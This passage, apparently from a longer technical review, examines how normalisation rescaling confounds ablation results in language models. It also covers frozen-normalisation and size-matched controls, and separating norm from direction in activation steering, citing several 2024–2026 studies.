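$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

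The first term is the change from rescaling the token's entire original logit, most of which came from other components. The second term is the loss of the head's content, slightly rescaled. If the ablation shortens the state, $S'$ is smaller than $S$, and the first term is positive for any token with a positive original logit.

The table applies the formula to a token with a logit of 10 and a head with a direct effect of 0.5, which the ablation reduces to zero.

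| $S/S'$ | Rescaling of the old logit | Loss of the head's content | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −0.20 | −0.49 | −0.69 | −0.19 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1.02 | +0.20 | −0.51 | −0.31 | +0.19 |
| 1.06 | +0.60 | −0.53 | +0.07 | +0.57 |

At a ratio of 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the ablation understates the head's contribution by more than a third. At 1.06, the logit rises, so removing a head that supported the correct token seems to help the model. If an ablation lengthens the state, as at a ratio of 0.98, the head looks more important than it was.

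The break-even ratio in this example is $10/9.5 = 1.053$, where the norm has fallen by 5 per cent, the same percentage that the head contributed to the logit. More generally, when the logit is positive, ablating a helpful last-layer head raises it whenever the norm falls by a larger percentage than the head contributed.

Even a ratio close to 1 matters, because the first term multiplies a large number. According to Rushing and Nanda, a direct effect above 1 is already significant in many models. The logits of two tokens can differ by 10 or more, and a ratio of 1.02 widens a gap of 10 by 0.2.

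The term "self-repair" overstates this effect, because the smaller divisor multiplies every logit by the same factor and so strengthens whatever the rest of the network predicts, right or wrong. If the correct token trails another token by 2 logits, a factor of 1.06 widens the deficit to 2.12, not counting the effect of the lost content. Rushing and Nanda came to regard the part of self-repair due to normalisation as a side effect of how ablations change the norm, though they had at first assumed that models repair themselves on purpose.

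### How large is the effect?

The formula predicts self-repair only if ablations shorten the state, and Rushing and Nanda argue that they should. A head with a large direct effect writes towards the correct token, and other components probably do too. The head's output is therefore likely to point along the residual stream, whereas an unrelated replacement is unlikely to.

They tested this on head 2 of layer 11 in Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well. They ablated it over a million tokens of The Pile and kept the 2 per cent of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The ratio $S/S'$ exceeded 1 on 90.66 per cent of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75 per cent under mean-ablation and 100 per cent under zero-ablation. We would expect this order from the norm algebra of ablation. The percentages probably overstate how often a typical ablation shortens the state,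 because the head's output is most likely to align with the stream on the selected tokens.

For another last-layer head of the same model, zero-ablation raised the correct logit on some tokens where the head had a positive direct effect. Only the final normalisation could have caused this. Zero-ablating a last-layer head of this model can shorten the stream by around 5 per cent, even without selecting tokens by direct effect. This is the break-even point in the example above, so the reversal doesn't require an extreme case. But the choice of ablation method doesn't always matter. In GPT2-small, zero-ablation changed the scaling factor much more than the other two methods for one last-layer head, but all three methods gave similar ratios for another head.

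To estimate the size of the effect across models, Rushing and Nanda split each head's self-repair into parts. They added up the changes in direct effect of every later head and MLP, and attributed the remainder to the final normalisation layer. They divided this remainder by the ablated head's direct effect on each token, clipped the ratio to between 0 and 100 per cent, and averaged it over the top 2 per cent of tokens. The average was around 30 per cent in many layers of most models.

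Rushing and Nanda warn that this figure shows the direction of the effect better than its size. Without the limits, tokens with a small direct effect produce huge ratios that dominate the average. With the limits, an average of 30 per cent could mean that normalisation repaired 30 per cent of the direct effect on every token, or that it repaired all of the effect on three tokens in ten and none on the rest. They say that the second case may be partly true of their data. In many cases the normalisation part was larger than the direct effect.

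The average has two further biases, which run in opposite directions. Setting negative values to zero discards the tokens on which normalisation made the damage worse, which pushes the average up. Measuring only the final normalisation layer pushes it down. An ablation also changes the scaling factors of earlier normalisation layers, and later heads and MLPs may respond to their rescaled inputs. The calculation counts these responses as repair by the heads and MLPs. Rushing and Nanda describe the 30 per cent as a share of all self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the direct effect. If a head regained 60 per cent of its direct effect, and normalisation contributed 30 of those points, normalisation would account for half of the repair.

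Normalisation can't be the whole explanation. A smaller final divisor multiplies every component's contribution by the same factor, but McGrath and colleagues saw one attention layer's contribution grow while those of the others stayed almost unchanged. Rushing and Nanda found a second mechanism in the MLPs, where some neurons partly cancel what an earlier head wrote and cancel less when that head is ablated. The neurons involved differ from prompt to prompt, but a few of them often account for much of this effect. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head of Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect on more than 40 per cent of the selected tokens.

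*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a third mechanism, inside attention. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that hold the same information. If a researcher suppresses the attention score of one position, the softmax shifts the weight to the other, because the attention weights must add up to 1, and the head's output stays the same. This repair doesn't involve a change in the norm of the state.

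### Freezing the scaling factors

Frozen normalisation removes the part of self-repair that comes from rescaling. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on the unaltered text and record the number by which each normalisation layer divides at each token.
2. Run the network again with the ablation in place, and make each normalisation layer divide by the recorded number instead of computing a new one.
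3. Compare the outputs of the two runs.

Freezing the final factor makes $S' = S$, so the first term of the formula vanishes and ablating a last-layer head changes the logit by exactly $\Delta\text{DE}$. For a head in an earlier layer, any remaining self-repair must come from changes in what the later components compute. A researcher can check the code by replaying the recorded numbers without an ablation, which should leave the output unchanged.

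In a stricter test to isolate the effect of normalisation, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head, froze the outputs of all later components, and compared the logits with and without a frozen normalisation factor. Letting the factor change recovered a significant part of the lost logit. They recommend freezing normalisation in ablation experiments or avoiding zero-ablation.

Restoring the norm of the final state cannot replace freezing. Suppose an ablation shortens the final state by 5 per cent, and a researcher rescales it to its original length. The final normalisation layer cancels the rescaling, so the logits are the same as without it. The remaining content still counts for more than before the ablation, because it makes up a larger share of the state. The final logits depend only on the state's direction, so the ablation affects them only by changing that direction. The formula separates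 this change into the lost content and the larger share of everything else.

Freezing the normalisation factors also makes the network sensitive to norm in a way it ordinarily isn't. With the final factor frozen, halving the final state halves the logits. So frozen normalisation suits experiments that delete or add content, but in an experiment that changes only the norm, it would create an effect that the real network doesn't have.

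### Freezing during backpropagation

Ablating every component separately takes one run of the network per component. Gradient methods need less computation because they estimate all the effects from a single backward pass. This pass computes the gradient, which is how fast the network's output would change with each activation. The methods then multiply each component's gradient by that component's output.

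These estimates contain the same confound. For a final RMSNorm layer with $\varepsilon = 0$ and a state of norm $r$, the gradient of the logit is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}}{\partial h} = \frac{w}{S} - \text{logit}\,\frac{h}{r^2}.$$

Multiplying by a component's output $c$ gives

$$c \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{logit}}{\partial h} = \underbrace{\frac{c \cdot w}{S}}_{\text{direct effect}} - \underbrace{\frac{c \cdot h}{r^2}}_{\text{share of squared norm}} \times\ \text{logit}.$$

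The direct effects of all the components add up to the logit, and their shares of the squared norm add up to 1. The estimates therefore add up to zero, however well the network predicts the token. A head that supplies 5 per cent of the logit and 5 per cent of the squared norm gets an estimate of zero, and ablating it would indeed have almost no effect.

Edin and colleagues treat the scaling factor as a constant during the backward pass, which removes the second term. This step, which they call Layernorm Freeze, is one of three changes their method, GIM, makes to ordinary backpropagation. The forward pass is unchanged, so the network never enters an abnormal state.

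To measure what each change contributes, the researchers removed one at a time and scored how well the method ranks the words of a prompt by importance. They used two scores, comprehensiveness, which rises if deleting the top-ranked words damages the prediction, and sufficiency, which falls if those words alone are enough to preserve it. Across the 30 combinations of five models and six datasets, removing the freeze made sufficiency worse in 29. For Llama-3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions, it rose from 0.22 to 0.57.

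The results for comprehensiveness were less uniform. It fell in 22 combinations, stayed level in two and rose in six. Five of those six rises were in Qwen-2.5 3B, for which the freeze seems to make this score worse. The experiment also doesn't show that the gains come only from removing a norm effect. Both scores measure what happens when several words are deleted at once, and the freeze may approximate such joint deletions better. Edin and colleagues expect the benefits to carry over to circuits, where they tested the full method but didn't remove its changes one by one.

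### Separating backup heads from rescaling

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used frozen normalisation to check a specific claim about self-repair. GPT-2-small had to name the right person in a sentence about Mary and John. Three attention heads, known as name movers, write the correct name to the output. Their direct effects add 2.52 to the margin between the correct and the wrong name, which is 2.57 in total. When the researchers zero-ablated all three heads, the margin fell only to 2.29.

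Earlier research had identified eight backup heads that take over. After the ablation, their combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads also rose, from −0.77 to +0.39.

Conditional co-ablation is a method for finding backups without knowing them in advance. It measures how much ablating a candidate head changes the output, first in the intact network and then with the name movers already ablated. The score is the increase from the first measurement to the second. A backup should have a large score, while a head that is irrelevant, or equally important in both conditions, should score near zero.

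Rescaling could distort these scores, because removing the name movers may shrink the final divisor, and a smaller divisor would enlarge the effect of every remaining head, backup or not. Gong and colleagues therefore repeated the test with every scaling factor frozen at its value from the intact run. Replaying these factors without an ablation reproduced the original logits to within 0.001.

They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head. Freezing the scaling factors raised it from 0.941 to 0.983, and also freezing the means that LayerNorm subtracts gave 0.978. With 8 backups and 133 other heads there are 1,064 pairs, so freezing the scaling factors alone cut the number of pairs in the wrong order from about 63 to about 18. The backups kept 81 per cent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell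 from close to zero to clearly negative.

On this evidence, only about a fifth of the backup heads' apparent growth depended on rescaling. Rescaling had also hidden a decline in the importance of the other heads. The ranking improved when Gong and colleagues removed the norm effect, which is good evidence that the backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers' content.

Two other results agree with this. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and total change to the output. Removing these sets gave an AUC of about 0.40, so a disturbance of the same size is not enough to reveal the backups. Without freezing, mean-ablation gave an AUC of 0.974 and resample ablation gave 0.961, both better than zero-ablation's 0.941. This fits the idea that large norm changes add noise to the ranking, although these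 ablations also differ from zero-ablation in other ways. The frozen test covers only one task in one small model.

### Is a frozen network still the same network?

Freezing the RMSNorm divisor can itself create a state that the network never produces. An RMSNorm layer normally outputs vectors of one fixed length, before $\gamma$ scales them. If an ablation shortens the state by 5 per cent and the divisor stays fixed, the next component receives an input 5 per cent shorter than any it received in training. An attention score is the dot product of a query from one position and a key from another, so if both are 5 per cent shorter, the score shrinks by about 10 per cent. If most of the network is ablated, the inputs might have a third of their usual length. The components may then fail because of the freeze rather than the missing content.

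The objection is weak for the final normalisation layer, because only a fixed matrix comes after it, and the matrix's output scales in proportion to the length of its input. Freezing only this layer removes the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda's formula describes without exposing any head or MLP to an abnormal input. Freezing the earlier layers is riskier. A conclusion that holds with and without the freeze, as in Gong and colleagues' experiment, deserves more trust than one that appears only with it.

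GPT2-small broke down when Heimersheim replaced all its scaling factors with constants, but this gives the objection little support. His constants were the same for nearly all tokens, whereas frozen normalisation uses the value recorded for each one. The breakdown shows that the original weights need roughly the right scale for each token, but a 5 per cent error might still do little harm.

Heimersheim argued that, because the retrained model learned so easily to work without the division, treating the scaling factor as a constant probably doesn't hide much important behaviour. But he estimated that the model's slightly higher loss was equivalent to shrinking it from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

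*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* extends his gradual retraining to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered version of The Pile, the final models had a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best model that kept LayerNorm, and longer training didn't close the gap. On the unfiltered version, the largest model had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although its median loss was nearly the same. A few sequences caused the whole difference. Without LayerNorm's division, nothing limits the length of the final state, which may be why the model became extremely overconfident on those sequences.

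These models also allow a direct test of the frozen calculation. On 1,000 passages of text, the researchers computed the contribution of each attention head in GPT-2 Small to the correct logit in two ways. The first used the recorded scaling factor. The second subtracted the head's output from the final state and let the final LayerNorm compute a new factor. The two results differed on average by 49 per cent of the typical size of the second (95 per cent confidence interval, 30 to 66 per cent). The difference was 58 per cent in a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm, and zero in the model without LayerNorm, because its final step is linear.

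The researchers regard the second number as the true direct effect and the difference as an error in the frozen calculation. Under Rushing and Nanda's definition, the first number is the direct effect and the difference is self-repair from the final normalisation. The difference is large enough that the choice between the numbers matters. The second number is the right one for predicting what GPT-2 would output if the head's contribution were removed just before the final LayerNorm. The first, frozen number is better for a claim about the head's own contribution, because the second also includes the effect of rescaling everything else.

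Removing LayerNorm did not significantly improve the accuracy of attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching, although many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors. Other non-linear steps must cause most of these errors. This doesn't contradict the gains that Edin and colleagues found, because they judged the estimates by the effect of deleting several words together rather than by how closely they matched the result of one patch.

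A retrained model is also imperfect evidence about the original. The retraining included a penalty that pushed every token's final state towards the same standard deviation, so the new models differ from GPT-2 in the quantity under study. GPT-2 also contains neurons that adjust its confidence through the normalisation factor, and these neurons are inactive in the retrained models. GPT-2 therefore makes some use of this factor, and freezing it during an ablation blocks that use along with the unwanted rescaling.

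## How can the size of an intervention be separated from its direction?

Frozen normalisation removes the rescaling that follows an ablation, but the ablation still moves the state, and any perturbation of that size at that point might make the network fail. Researchers test for this with a size-matched control. They take the perturbation $\delta = h' - h$ that the real intervention adds, build another vector $\delta'$ of the same length without the content under test, add it at the same place, and compare the results. If the control does as much damage as the real ablation, the damage is not evidence about what the component computed.

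### What each control holds fixed

There are several ways to build $\delta'$, and they differ in how much of $\delta$ they keep.

| Control | Construction | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | Draw random numbers and rescale them to the length of $\delta$ | Length |
| Shuffled channels | Move the coordinates of $\delta$ to different places | Length and the list of values |
| Flipped signs | Reverse the sign of about half the coordinates, chosen at random | Length and the size of every coordinate |
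| Shuffled labels | Swap the positive and negative examples in about half the pairs, recompute the steering vector and rescale it | Length, examples and extraction procedure |
| Equal disruption | Tune the strength of a random vector until it changes unrelated outputs as much as the steering vector does | Effect on unrelated outputs, but not length |

Shuffling channels and flipping signs are suitable controls for ablations, because an ablation's perturbation differs from input to input. Applying the same permutation $\Pi$ to every perturbation preserves their norms and the angles between them, since $(\Pi\delta_1)\cdot(\Pi\delta_2) = \delta_1\cdot\delta_2$. Using the same sign flips for every input does too. Adding a single random vector on every input would not preserve these norms and angles.

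Shuffling can move a large value into a channel that is normally close to zero, which may be unusually harmful. Flipping signs avoids this but leaves about half the coordinates of the real perturbation unchanged, so a later component that reads only those coordinates would still receive the real perturbation.

A label-shuffled vector is still a combination of differences between real activations, so it points in a direction in which the examples vary. This makes it a stricter control than a vector drawn from the whole space.

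### What equal size leaves unmatched

Two perturbations of equal size can leave the state with different norms, because the new norm also depends on the angle between the perturbation and the state. For example, if the state has norm 20, adding a random orthogonal vector of norm 5 raises the state's norm to 20.6, while deleting a component of norm 5 whose cosine with the state is 0.5 lowers it to 18.0. Both perturbations turn the state by almost the same angle, 14.0 and 13.9 degrees, so their effects differ almost entirely in the resulting norm. If a later component then adds an output of norm 5 at right angles to the perturbed state, it turns the shorter state by 15.5 degrees and the longer one by 13.6.

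In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector is nearly orthogonal to the state (their cosine is typically about 0.016 in magnitude), so adding one as a control nearly always lengthens the state slightly. Deleting a component usually shortens it. If a zero-ablation does more damage than its random control, the extra damage could therefore still be a norm effect.

A stricter control would split $\delta$ into components parallel and perpendicular to the state, keep the parallel component, and replace the perpendicular one with a random vector of the same length that is also perpendicular to the state. The perturbation size, the new norm and the angle of rotation would then match the real intervention, and only the direction of rotation would differ. The MambaVision and steering experiments below match fewer of these quantities, so they separate size from direction better than they separate norm from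 direction.

### Block ablation in MambaVision

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tests whether the damage from ablating a block in an image classifier reflects what the block computes. The classifier, MambaVision, splits an image into patches and passes information between them using attention blocks and Mamba mixers. The mixers scan the patches in sequence. In each stage that contains both, the mixers come first.

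The researchers mean-ablated one block at a time, using the mean over 256 reference images. As a control, they added the same perturbation with its channels shuffled, using ten permutations. They tested each condition on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes. The content effect is the accuracy under the control minus the accuracy under the real ablation, so a positive value means that the real ablation reduced accuracy more.

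MambaVision-T, the smallest of three models, had an accuracy of 82.19 per cent when unaltered. Single ablations lowered this by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled perturbations lowered it by nearly the same amount. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Since a non-significant difference doesn't show that two quantities are equal, Kousar and Zia had chosen a margin of ±0.10 points before the ten-permutation runs and checked that the interval lay inside it. Flipping signs instead of shuffling gave an interval of −0.036 to +0.030.

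Removing the first attention block of the third stage caused a drop of 1.13 points, the largest for any block, so in an ordinary ablation study it would count as the most important block in the model. But shuffled perturbations at the same place caused an average drop of 1.29 points. Removing the last attention block reduced the score by only 0.23 points, but its controls reduced it by 0.04. This was the only block of MambaVision-T where the real ablation did significantly more damage than the controls after correction for multiple tests.

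Damage depended strongly on where the perturbation entered. Ablating one attention block caused 0.58 points of damage and ablating one Mamba mixer caused 0.08, although both perturbations were about 0.19 times the size of the stream. The difference could come from the type of block or its depth, which this experiment can't separate because the two always coincide.

The control is useful only if its result can differ from that of the real ablation, so Kousar and Zia also ran the test on two image classifiers that use only attention, and found that it can detect content. In DeiT-Small, ablating the second layer lowered the score by 9.7 points and the control lowered it by 5.4, a content effect of 4.2 points. The largest content effect in Swin-T was 1.0 point.

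Averaging over blocks can hide content effects. In Swin-T, the average content effect was only +0.07 points, even though the real ablation did significantly more damage than the control in six blocks and significantly less in two. The narrow interval for MambaVision-T is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and the block-by-block results matter more. No MambaVision model had more than two blocks with a significant content effect, and none of these effects exceeded 0.33 points in either direction.

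### The result relative to the damage

MambaVision's content effects are partly small because its blocks do little damage in the first place. If removing a block costs 0.1 points, the real ablation can't be a full point worse than its control. Kousar and Zia therefore also calculated a content share $R$, given by

$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_j \max(0,\; E_j^2 - \sigma_j^2)}{\sum_j D_j^2},$$

where $E_j$ is the content effect of block $j$, $\sigma_j^2$ is its sampling variance and $D_j$ is the damage from the real ablation. A share of 0 means that the controls reproduce the damage of every block, and a share of 1 means that the content effects are as large as the damage. Squaring $E_j$ prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling.

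| Model | Mean damage per block (points) | Largest excess of real damage over control (points) | Content share, accuracy | Content share, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 4.22 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Measured by accuracy, the MambaVision models' content shares are comparable to Swin-T's and far below DeiT-Small's. The absolute results therefore overstate the contrast with Swin-T, because MambaVision differs mainly in how little accuracy it loses when any one block is removed. The estimate for MambaVision-B is too noisy to distinguish from zero.

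The last column uses the correct class's rank among the network's 1,000 scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor changes the probabilities but not the order, so rank separates changes in ordering from changes in confidence. In MambaVision-T, real and control ablations had different effects on the correct class's probability in almost every block, but nearly the same effect on its rank, so these differences look like shifts in confidence. A change in a final divisor could produce such a shift, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

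The number of permutations also matters. The apparent content effect in the first block of Swin-T fell from 1.65 points with one permutation to 0.32 with ten. Three blocks of MambaVision-B also looked content-specific with one permutation but not with ten.

Kousar and Zia also tried resampling, which did significantly more damage than mean-ablation in seven of the 12 blocks and significantly less in none. Resampling also moves the state further, so this comparison can't separate the effect of false content from the effect of size. Still, the ranking of the blocks was almost the same under both methods.

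Whether real and control damage are nearly equal also depends on the images. With Gaussian noise added to the images, ablating the first Mamba mixer did 4.1 points more damage than its controls, while ablating the most sensitive attention block did 4.0 points less. Real and control damage also differed in four or five blocks under blur and JPEG compression, but in none under reduced contrast. Content that seems unimportant on clean images may therefore matter on degraded ones.

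### Where content matters: whole groups of blocks

Content had a much larger effect when the researchers removed many blocks at once. Ablating all six Mamba mixers of MambaVision-T lowered the score by 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum of the drops from ablating each one separately. Ablating all six attention blocks lowered it by 20.6 points, 7.0 times the corresponding sum. When the researchers shuffled the perturbation of each block with its own permutation, the drops were only 1.3 points for the mixers and 4.2 points for the attention blocks.

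This comparison is flawed because the control may move the residual stream less than the intervention does, even though each of its parts has the right size. Perturbations from different blocks add up in the stream, and their sum is longer if they point the same way. Two perturbations of size 5 add up to 10 if they are parallel, but to 7.1 if they are orthogonal. Separate permutations destroy any alignment between blocks.

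Kousar and Zia therefore repeated the control with one shared permutation per stage, which preserves the angles between the perturbations. The losses rose to 1.8 points for the Mamba mixers and 7.8 for the attention blocks, still far below the real losses. Across all three model sizes, removing a group caused a loss 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of its members' separate losses, compared with 1.4 to 2.5 times for the aligned controls.

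The blocks in a group therefore seem to hold overlapping content, so the others can compensate if one is lost, much like self-repair in language models. The evidence is weaker for pairs of blocks, since only one of the four pairs with the strongest interaction still did significantly more joint damage than its aligned control.

Even the aligned control doesn't preserve the angle between each perturbation and the stream, so part of the difference between the real and control losses could come from a change in the stream's norm, if real ablation shortens the stream and shuffling doesn't. The real ablations also moved the stream further by the end of the network. For the attention group, the displacement was 0.47 of the stream's size, compared with 0.29 for the aligned control, even though the individual perturbations had the same size. The later layers therefore amplified the real perturbations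 more than the shuffled ones.

### Controls for steering

In a steering experiment, the size-matched control shows whether any vector of the same length as the steering vector would change the behaviour. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used three such controls with contrastive activation addition, which computes a steering vector by averaging the differences between activations on answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. The study covered seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layer and strength of each intervention using one set of questions and measured its effect on another.

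The effect of an intervention was the change in probability of whichever of two answers matched the behaviour, counted as positive if it went the intended way. The mean gain over 109 interventions was 0.124. Raj compared each intervention with 20 random vectors of equal length, 20 label-shuffled vectors, and 20 random vectors tuned to disrupt unrelated outputs as much as the intervention did. Raj measured this disruption on 48 prompts about the other behaviours, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In every model, all three controls had mean gains between −0.011 and 0.014.

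These means are weaker evidence than they look. A random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and for small perturbations opposite vectors have opposite effects, so the effects would cancel in the average even if every random vector changed the behaviour a great deal.

A better test is how often the real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls. Based on the per-model rates, this happened in 105 of the 109 interventions when the controls were random vectors of equal length, 92 when they were matched for disruption, and 79 when they were built from shuffled labels. In Llama 3.1, the real vector passed the shuffled-label test in only 17 of 32 cases. So the learned direction usually matters, but some directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels also change the behaviour substantially.

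The side effects may depend more on size. Raj tested 56 of the interventions on ordinary text and found that the increase in prediction error had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the size of the perturbation relative to the norm of the stream. Raj did not run the controls on this measure, so the result is only a correlation.

### When other directions work as well

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared a steering vector with more demanding alternatives of equal length. They used function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. The task was English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model and changing present-tense verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model. For each model, they scrambled the examples in 64 prompts so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the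 task, then tried to restore the right answer by steering.

They scored each intervention by how much it raised the target answer's log-probability relative to an alternative. A score of 1 equals the gain from copying in the activations of the unscrambled prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. There were four comparison directions:

- the difference between the activations on the correct and scrambled versions of the prompt
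- the average of this difference over other prompts
- the function vector of another task
- a random direction

In Llama, the task's own function vector scored 0.824, while the four comparison directions scored between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the function vector scored 0.544, but the three structured comparison directions scored at least as well, from 0.612 to 0.665. The random direction scored 0.175.

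In Qwen, another task's function vector also worked at this length, while the random vector did much less. Direction therefore mattered, but the effect didn't depend on the particular direction extracted for the task. If Shih and colleagues had compared the Qwen vector only with the random direction, they could easily have concluded that its effect was specific to the task.

The function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change between scrambled and correct prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to the natural length, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.017. In Llama, the effect therefore needed both the right direction and an unnaturally large size. Copying in the natural activation at that one layer also had almost no effect, so the successful steering did not work by recreating the model's normal state there.

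### Random directions are not always neutral

A large enough random perturbation can disrupt a model's output, and the disruption can look like a change in the behaviour being measured. Researchers often treat random directions as harmless, and in some experiments they are. For example, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found that random vectors had no effect on how often a model declined to answer.

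In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered the stories written by OLMo-3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model. They generated 100 stories per condition and measured the share of events that changed relations between characters, which they called social events. At the second-highest strength, adding the steering vector raised this share by 17 percentage points and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At the highest strength, the changes were +26 and −33 points. A random vector of the same length, orthogonal to the steering vector, also lowered the share at both strengths.

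The unsteered stories are therefore the wrong baseline for judging the direction. Measured against the random vector instead, adding the steering vector had a larger effect and subtracting it had a smaller one. Relative to the unsteered stories, subtracting the vector also changed the share more than adding it did, as we would expect if any large intervention lowered the share by a few points. The scoring could contribute to this, because a story with no events counted as zero, so a vector that merely broke the story would appear to reduce social events. In an earlier test on Gemma, adding and subtracting the steering vector both lowered the share at high strengths, and many of the outputs degenerated. Jung and colleagues used only one random vector in the main experiment, so it's unclear how typical its effect was.

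A control can also be too harsh. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the real ablation lowered performance by 1.4 points and the shuffled control lowered it by 10.1. Kousar and Zia suggest shuffling can be harsh in networks with outlier channels because it moves large values into channels whose values are normally small. They could rule this out as an explanation of the overall MambaVision result because flipping signs, which keeps every value in its own channel, led to the same conclusion.

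A random vector can also be too mild a control. Suppose that the activations in a 4,096-dimensional stream vary mainly along 100 directions, and that the later layers respond mainly to these. A random perturbation of size 5 has only about $\sqrt{100/4096} \approx 0.16$ of its length in this subspace, so it moves the state by about 0.8 within it. A real perturbation of size 5 may lie almost entirely within the subspace, and would then disrupt the model more than the control does, whether or not its direction had any specific meaning.

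This problem affected research on the errors in sparse autoencoders' reconstructions. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT2-small with their reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random points did. The reconstructions also tended to have too small a norm, but Gurnee found that this did not explain the gap. The results suggested that the errors removed something the model's predictions particularly depended on.

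In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) then built random directions that reflect how real activations vary. Compared with this baseline, the damage from the reconstruction errors no longer looked abnormally high. The original comparison had matched the distance correctly, but most of its random points lay in directions to which the model was less sensitive. A fair control therefore needs realistic directions as well as the right distance.

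A model's own features can also serve as controls. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for features that were active both when a language model answered a question directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first. Removing these shared features from the direct run lowered the probability of the answer. Removing features that were active only in the direct run, chosen to give a perturbation of matching length, had an effect close to zero across five models and four datasets. This control is more realistic than a random vector because every removed feature was active on that input.

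### What passing or failing a control licenses

If an intervention has a larger effect than its size-matched controls, a researcher can conclude that the effect depends on the direction of the perturbation, given its size and where it is applied. This doesn't show that the direction represents the concept it is labelled with. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether an action was taboo, normal or expected. In those questions, A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed which letter stood for which judgement.

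If the answer letters are reassigned so that A means "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", a vector that represents "expected" should favour A, while one that represents the letter C should still favour C. After subtracting the average effect of random vectors of equal length, Gao and colleagues found that the preference for the original letters rose by 3.00 on their log-likelihood scale, while the preference for the original meanings fell by 0.33. The vectors had direction-specific effects, but mainly on the letters. On another dataset of moral judgements, the effects followed the meanings more than the letters. A size-matched control can't show whether a vector represents the letter or the meaning, because both are part of its direction.

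Gao and colleagues also isolated the part of each vector that lay in a small subspace to which the model's choice of letter was sensitive. This part had 15 per cent of the vector's squared length, or 39 per cent of its length, but produced 96 per cent of the effect on the letters. Two vectors of equal length can therefore have different effects depending on how much of each lies in such a subspace.

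If the real intervention has no larger effect than its controls, that effect is not evidence about the component's content. But the component may still compute something important. Ablating MambaVision-T's attention blocks one at a time seemed to have almost the same effect as meaningless perturbations, yet removing all six did 12.8 points more damage than the aligned control. A test that fails to detect a difference supports a claim of no difference only if its interval is narrow compared with the damage, and the interval for MambaVision-B was not.

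## When steering works, how much is due to the angle and how much to the norm?

Steering lets researchers separate norm from direction more cleanly than ablation does, because they can choose the new direction and the new norm independently, whereas deleting a component changes the norm by an amount they don't control. They can therefore compare two activations that point in exactly the same direction but differ in length. Such comparisons suggest that the angle causes most of the effect of steering, including most of the damage, and that the norm matters mainly when the steering is very strong.

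### One steering vector, many different edits

Let $c$ be the cosine between a state $h$ and the steering direction $s$, and let $a = \alpha/r$ be the strength of the steering relative to the state's norm. Adding $\alpha s$ changes the norm from $r$ to $r'$ and the cosine from $c$ to $c'$, where

$$\frac{r'}{r} = \sqrt{1 + 2ac + a^2}, \qquad c' = \frac{c + a}{\sqrt{1 + 2ac + a^2}}.$$

Both results depend on the state's norm and starting cosine, so the same vector has different effects on different tokens. The table shows the results of adding a vector of length 10 to each of five states.

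| Norm before | Cosine before | Norm after | Change in norm | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 14.1 | +41% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0 | 22.4 | +12% | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 24.9 | +24% | 0.64 |
| 20 | −0.5 | 17.3 | −13% | 0 |
| 280 | 0 | 280.2 | +0.1% | 0.04 |

The state with a cosine of −0.5 gets shorter because the vector cancels the part that pointed away from $s$. The vector hardly affects the state of norm 280, which is like the first token's state in some models, where it can be 14 times as long as the others. The strength $\alpha$ is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has been steered. When Aparin and Gaintseva tuned $\alpha$ to reach a chosen average cosine, the cosines of individual tokens still varied widely around that average.

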